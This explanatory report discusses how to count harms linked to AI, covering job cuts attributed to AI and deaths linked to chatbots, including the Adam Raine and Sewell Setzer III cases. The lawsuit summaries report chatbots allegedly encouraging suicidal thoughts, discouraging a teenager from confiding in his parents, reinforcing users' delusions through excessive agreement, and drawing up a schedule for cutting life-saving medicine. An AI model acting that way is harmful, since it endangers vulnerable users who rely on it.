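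Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary far more than AI's real effect probably does. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%. A few large announcements could explain much of the peak, and employers may also have changed the reasons they gave. "Market and economic conditions" has since overtaken AI as the most common reason for cuts announced in 2026.

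#### Why employers' reasons can mislead

Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic might prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Such a layoff would fail the but-for test but still be counted in the 208,000. Wilkins (2026) cautions in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce, a reason to doubt that software has taken over all of the work.

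Some job cuts are harder to classify. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks them, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". A company might dismiss 1,000 people to pay for data centres without automating their work. They would have kept their jobs if the company hadn't spent the money on AI, so AI still contributed to the harm.

Employers' statements can also miss many job losses. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 junior programmers leave each year. The company normally replaces all 20, but after adopting AI it replaces only five, so it cuts 15 jobs without laying anyone off. Goldman's count also omits planned jobs that a company never advertises. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which jobs left unfilled or never created could matter more than layoffs.

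Companies may also delay layoffs due to automation until an economic downturn. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically done this. Employers can then truthfully cite the downturn, and a count based on their statements will miss AI's part in the layoffs.

#### What employment trends add

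Employment trends can reflect people who were never hired, as well as those laid off. As of June 2026, Goldman's model estimated that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects, more than twice the average monthly number of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap is only a rough sign of what layoff announcements leave out.

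A study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in August 2026 suggests that the youngest workers have lost the most. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). As with excess deaths, the result depends on how well the researchers estimated the expected level.

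People who do lose their jobs may be worse off for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that they take about five weeks longer to find work and that those aged 35 and over fare worst. Young people therefore seem to suffer most in hiring, and older workers after a layoff. Breaking indicators down by age, as UNIDIR advises, would help because an average for all workers could hide both effects.

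Goldman also found that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, and that the relationship is statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with AI eliminating jobs, but it does not establish the cause. Technology companies may have both adopted AI early and hired too many people a few years before, in which case their employment would have fallen even if AI had made no difference.

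Comparing similar employers would give stronger evidence of causation. Suppose junior hiring fell by 20% at accountancy firms that adopted AI in 2025 and by 12% at similar firms that waited. AI may explain the eight-point difference, but this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Firms that already planned to shrink may have been more eager to adopt AI, which would make its effect look too large. But if the early adopters took clients from the other firms, AI also caused some of the 12% fall there, and its effect would look too small.

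The first level of the chain is also hard to measure consistently over time. The US Census Bureau reports that 25% of American workplaces use AI. But in November 2025 it widened its question to cover use in any part of a business, so its older figures are not directly comparable.

### Showing gains beside losses

AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that construction work connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. It is tempting to subtract the 208,000 layoffs and report a net gain of 111,000 jobs, but the two figures measure different things:

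| | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 208,000 | 319,000 |
| Period | May 2023 to October 2026 | Since 2022 |
| Method | Count of layoffs that companies attributed to AI | Estimate of construction jobs above the trend |
| Main weakness | Leaves out hiring freezes and unfilled posts | Depends on the trend Goldman assumed |
| How long the effect lasts | Some workers take weeks longer to find a job | The work ends when the building is finished |

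Even with perfect figures, a net total would not show who gained and who lost. Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and few of those workers will move to Louisiana to become electricians on building sites. Official monthly figures have the same weakness. American payrolls fell by only 6,000 in November 2026, but specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, so the rest of the economy lost 14,800. A table listing gains and losses separately by occupation and region would be much more useful to a government deciding where to pay for retraining.

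Patching also has benefits that a list of outages leaves out. The NSA lost a network for three days, but an attacker who used an unpatched flaw might have done far worse. Nobody can identify the attacks that a patch prevented, so a researcher would have to estimate their number by comparing patched and unpatched servers. Suppose that in one month attackers break into 30 of every 10,000 unpatched servers and five of every 10,000 patched ones. If the servers are otherwise alike, patching 10,000 of them prevents about 25 break-ins a month. The researcher could report that figure beside the number of servers that failed to restart, along with how a typical break-in and a typical outage affected the people who relied on the servers.

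## Counting deaths linked to chatbots

When someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, a complete record of the conversations may remain. Investigators seldom have such a full record of what an AI system did before a death. But even from a complete log, they can't tell whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, and nobody knows how many other people have died leaving chatbot logs on their phones that no one has read.

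### Twenty deaths or forty?

No public body appears to keep an official list of these deaths. Several unofficial counts exist, and each covers something different:

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Tuovinen, 2025 | Suicides in three AI incident trackers with a suspected link to a chatbot | 2 |
| LLMDeathCount, March 2026 | Deaths that the site links to chatbots | 23 |
| Human Line Project, March 2026 | Suicides among the stories it has collected | 15 |
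| Scoping review of news articles | Psychiatric crises, fatal or not, that followed chatbot use | 36 |

The first figure comes from *Death by AI*, for which Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. MEXC's *LLM deaths reach 23* (2026) gives the LLMDeathCount total. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, gathers accounts from people whose lives chatbots have disrupted. It has collected accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations from 22 countries, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News.

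The jump from two deaths to 23 partly reflects delayed reports, so it does not mean that chatbots became ten times as dangerous in a year. For example, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died in November 2023, but her family did not sue Character.AI until 2025. Families may also take months to find the conversations, and some will never look for them.

News reports and court filings up to early November 2026 cover at least 18 suicides of people who had used a chatbot, and four other deaths of users, including an overdose and an epileptic seizure. They also cover about 19 people whom chatbot users killed or are accused by prosecutors of killing. The total is a little over 20 for users alone, or a little over 40 with these victims included.

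The third group varies a great deal. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself brought the first lawsuit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025). The son's conversations with the chatbot had allegedly fed his delusions about her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide of this kind. In the case of a mass shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the attack, and the main criticism was that its staff had not told the police. There is much better reason to include the Connecticut case in a list of harms from chatbots than the British Columbia one.

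Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that a woman died of an epileptic seizure after the chatbot designed a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. The claim doesn't involve emotional attachment or suicide, so her death would belong on a list of deaths from dangerous advice but not on a list of "AI psychosis" cases.

### What it takes to get on a list

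Tuovinen counted two suicides and included only cases already in a tracker. The scoping review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* included only cases with a news article about a specific person whose crisis was linked in time to chatbot use. It found 71 articles about 36 cases, so counting articles would have nearly doubled the total.

LLMDeathCount is a campaigning site. In *LLMDeathCount.com*, a post introducing the site, brianpeiris says that it exists to remember those affected and to "call out the dangers of AI". The post gives no standard of proof. A campaign can still keep an accurate list. Iraq Body Count's founders had strong views about the war, but they published their rules so that critics could check each entry.

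The AI Incident Database needs only one adequate source to list an incident, and that source can be a lawsuit. Its editors titled Incident 1783 "ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Suicidal Thinking Before a 15-Year-Old Boy's Death in Lebanon". The boy's death is a fact, and "allegedly" applies to what the chatbot did. MEXC, however, writes of "deaths caused by" language models. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) uses nearly as strong a phrase, "directly resulted in severe harm", although its evidence is parents' testimony to senators.

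Lawsuits help identify deaths linked to chatbots but are a poor unit for counting them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints that eight American states and several private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. One concerns the death of the boy in Lebanon, Mathias Habib, and another the collection of children's data. The states' complaints share long identical passages, so one death could appear as an example in several of them. It could also appear in a suit by the family, in dozens of news articles and on every list above.

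### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

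OpenAI denies responsibility. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company told the court Raine had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of service and ignored its requests to seek help. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The case is pending.

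Both sides rely on the same conversations, which is strong evidence that they took place. But the public has mostly seen passages that one side or the other selected. The linguistic study *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!"* (2026) used excerpts from the complaints about Raine and Zane Shamblin, a young man who died in July 2025. It found that ChatGPT sometimes wrote like a supportive friend or wise therapist, and sometimes like someone grooming a child. The excerpts are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in those passages, but not of how often it wrote that way. OpenAI's hundred referrals have the same weakness, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

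### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, accusing it of marketing an untested product without adequate safeguards. Her complaint quotes a conversation shortly before his death in which he expressed suicidal thoughts and a character affectionately urged him to "come home". That reply was unsafe for a suicidal child, whether it is read as encouragement to die or as a line of romantic fiction from software that had failed to detect the danger.

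Character.AI announced new protections for users under 18 in the month of the lawsuit, and a year later said it would bar them from open-ended chats with its characters. Its lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge let it continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a January 2026 Guardian report that Google and Character.AI would settle the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The parties did not disclose the terms.

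A settlement like this gives a casualty recorder little evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, because companies settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial as well as strong claims they expect to lose. The settlement also meant that no jury heard the company's or the family's experts on what else might have contributed.

### Grading the two cases

The quality of the sources and the strength of the causal link need separate grades, and it helps to grade the chatbot's replies separately from the death:

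| | Adam Raine | Sewell Setzer III |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the conversations | Strong: both sides cite them | Fair: the complaint quotes them, but no trial tested them |
| The chatbot gave unsafe replies | Probable | Probable |
| The replies contributed to the death | Possible | Possible |
| Other causes raised | Earlier suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI | Not tested at trial |
| Legal outcome by late 2026 | Pending | Settled |

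Neither court has ruled on whether a chatbot caused the death, and no coroner appears to have published a finding on this in either case. A coroner's ruling of suicide would not settle the question, because it establishes how someone died, not everything that led to the death. If an expert with access to the full logs and medical records concluded that the person would not have died without the chatbot's replies, "probable" would be a fair grade.

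Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI points to, are relevant but do not rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause. Under Rothman and Greenland's model, long-standing distress and a harmful conversation can be two components of the same cause. Raine might have died even without the chatbot, or he might have been vulnerable enough for its replies to push him into acting.

The "possible" grade covers only whether the outcome would have been different without the chatbot's messages. Some readers will find it too weak, because many people would hold an adult who sent a child the messages in these complaints partly to blame without asking what would have happened otherwise. They could be right about the blame. The "probable" in the row above already records that the chatbot behaved dangerously.

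Harm from a chatbot's replies is direct because it doesn't depend on the loss of a service. But plaintiffs in several of the cases against OpenAI also claim that ChatGPT kept people from getting professional help, which would be an indirect harm because it comes through the loss of care. A record of one death could therefore need two links, each with its own grade.

### More than a million users a week

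In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users showed signs of a mental health emergency. In a given week, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure quoted in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* converts the 0.07% to 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. On that basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. No later figures appear to have replaced these.

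OpenAI's figures measure distress among people who use ChatGPT, not how much of that distress ChatGPT caused. The 1.2 million will include people who came to the chatbot because they were already suicidal, people who got worse while using it, and people who felt better afterwards, and the percentages don't distinguish between them.

The AI-generated text in *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), from the OECD's monitor, wrongly describes OpenAI's data as "showing a direct or indirect causal link" between the chatbot and serious harm.

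The numbers are also uncertain as a measure of distress. Software classified the conversations, and even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in every 2,000, mistakes would account for about 400,000 of the 1.2 million. It could also miss people who never mention their plans. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly figure, because the same person may be in crisis for many weeks.

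### Ninety thousand deaths with no effect from AI

The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The true baseline depends on who the users are. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, or roughly 15 per 100,000. At the American rate, the baseline for a billion users would be nearly 150,000 deaths a year.

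OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar estimate. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* explains that he started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that a tenth of those people had talked to ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500. The figure is reasonable as a rough baseline, but it became misleading when people repeated it online as the number of deaths that ChatGPT had failed to prevent or had even caused.

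If only one in ten of the 90,000 had discussed something personal with a chatbot in their last week, relatives could find 9,000 such conversations even if no chatbot had ever done any harm. Finding that someone used a chatbot before they died is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot harmed them, and what the chatbot wrote matters much more.

Raw death counts don't allow a fair comparison between products with very different numbers of users. In *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, Harrison Dupré compared at least eight deaths publicly linked to ChatGPT with at least two linked to a highly caffeinated drink that the restaurant chain Panera withdrew. The article's point about how differently the two companies responded is fair, but the counts don't show which product is riskier, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week and far fewer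 must have bought the lemonade.

None of this shows that the effect of chatbots is small. If they raised the suicide rate among a billion users by 1%, another 900 people would die each year, many times the number on any list, and a 1% decrease would prevent as many deaths. But a recession that raised the underlying rate from 9.0 to 9.1 per 100,000 would add 1,000 deaths and hide either effect.

### Evidence of harm and of help

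Researchers have begun to study larger groups, though each method leaves out something important. The hospital study that quotes OpenAI's psychosis figure searched electronic records at a large American medical centre for patients whose symptoms had worsened through conversations with a chatbot. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis. Many cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for agreeing too readily with its users. The researchers state that their design cannot establish causation.

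They put the prevalence of such cases at 0.013%, conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, and suggest that this "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because the hospital figure covers patients whose notes describe a chatbot making them worse, while OpenAI's covers users who may have psychosis or mania for any reason. The hospital figure is also probably too low, since a doctor who never asks about chatbots will not write anything down about them.

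Another project analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and found that users and chatbots had both contributed to delusions, with the chatbot helping to keep them going, according to Tech Policy Press. This is useful evidence of how the harm develops, but some of the logs came from people who had submitted them to the Human Line Project because something had gone wrong. Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe "disempowerment", which can include distorting a user's sense of reality, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* This is better evidence of how common such conversations are, but researchers can't tell from a conversation what the user did next.

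Surveys suggest that many teenagers have received dangerous replies from chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7% (about 510) said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% (about 450) said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Teenagers may differ in what they call encouragement, and the survey does not show how many acted on it. But if even a tenth of these reports are accurate, the incident databases are missing nearly all such conversations.

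The same review mentions a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. This is evidence that heavy users differ from other people to begin with, which would bias a simple comparison of the two groups' suicide rates.

There is also evidence of benefit. More than a third of British adults in an October 2025 survey had used a chatbot to support their mental health, though that doesn't show that it helped them. A research review covered in Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (2026) links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and self-harm, but also lists short-term relief from loneliness. The clinical paper *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* accepts that many of the benefits are real but warns that a minority of users develop delusions or enter a suicidal crisis over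 days or weeks.

Some people credit a chatbot with saving their lives. In a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A recorder should treat these accounts like the ones about harm. The students know how they felt, but not what would have happened without Replika, so their accounts should also be graded "possible". Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, in which users' symptoms of depression improved more than those of people on a waiting list. That result may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss almost any topic for hours.

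Incident databases don't record deaths that were prevented. Even if chatbots prevented ten suicides for each one they contributed to, the databases would include only the suicides they contributed to.

### Three separate lines

The UN's layers for conflict deaths suggest a way to report all this without mixing different kinds of evidence:

| Line | What it would contain | What can be entered today |
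|---|---|---|
| Documented cases | Deaths that someone has checked individually, with a grade for each link | At least 22 deaths of users and about 19 of other people, with most links still ungraded |
| Estimated unrecorded cases | Similar deaths that no list contains | Nothing reliable |
| Population effect | Suicides above or below the baseline because of chatbots | Nothing, not even whether the number is positive or negative |

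The lines should not be added together. The population effect would already include deaths from the first two, minus any that chatbots prevented.

Capture–recapture cannot yet estimate how many deaths are missing from both lists, because nobody appears to have published how many of LLMDeathCount's 23 deaths are also among the Human Line Project's 15. Even with that number, an estimate would mean little, because one list covers several kinds of death and the other only suicides, and both depend on families who chose to speak out.

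Coroners could produce a better estimate from a random sample of suicides, which would not depend on who hired a lawyer or spoke to a journalist. Suppose investigators sampled 500 American suicides and, with the families' permission, checked each person's phone for chatbot conversations. If ten of the phones contained replies that encouraged suicide, that would be 2%, or roughly 980 of the country's 49,000 suicides in a year. This would estimate how many deaths followed unsafe replies, but investigators would still have to judge how often the replies made a difference. Families who refused might also differ from those who agreed.

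The third line needs a comparison group and long-term data. In March, the World Health Organization published the conclusions of a workshop that recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Companies could provide a comparison group by introducing new safeguards to a randomly chosen half of their users first. With 400 million people in each half, about 36,000 in each would normally die by suicide in a year, and researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2% in suicides. This would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of chatbots as a whole. Researchers would also need to match accounts to death records, since a company usually can't tell whether someone who stopped logging in has died or lost interest.
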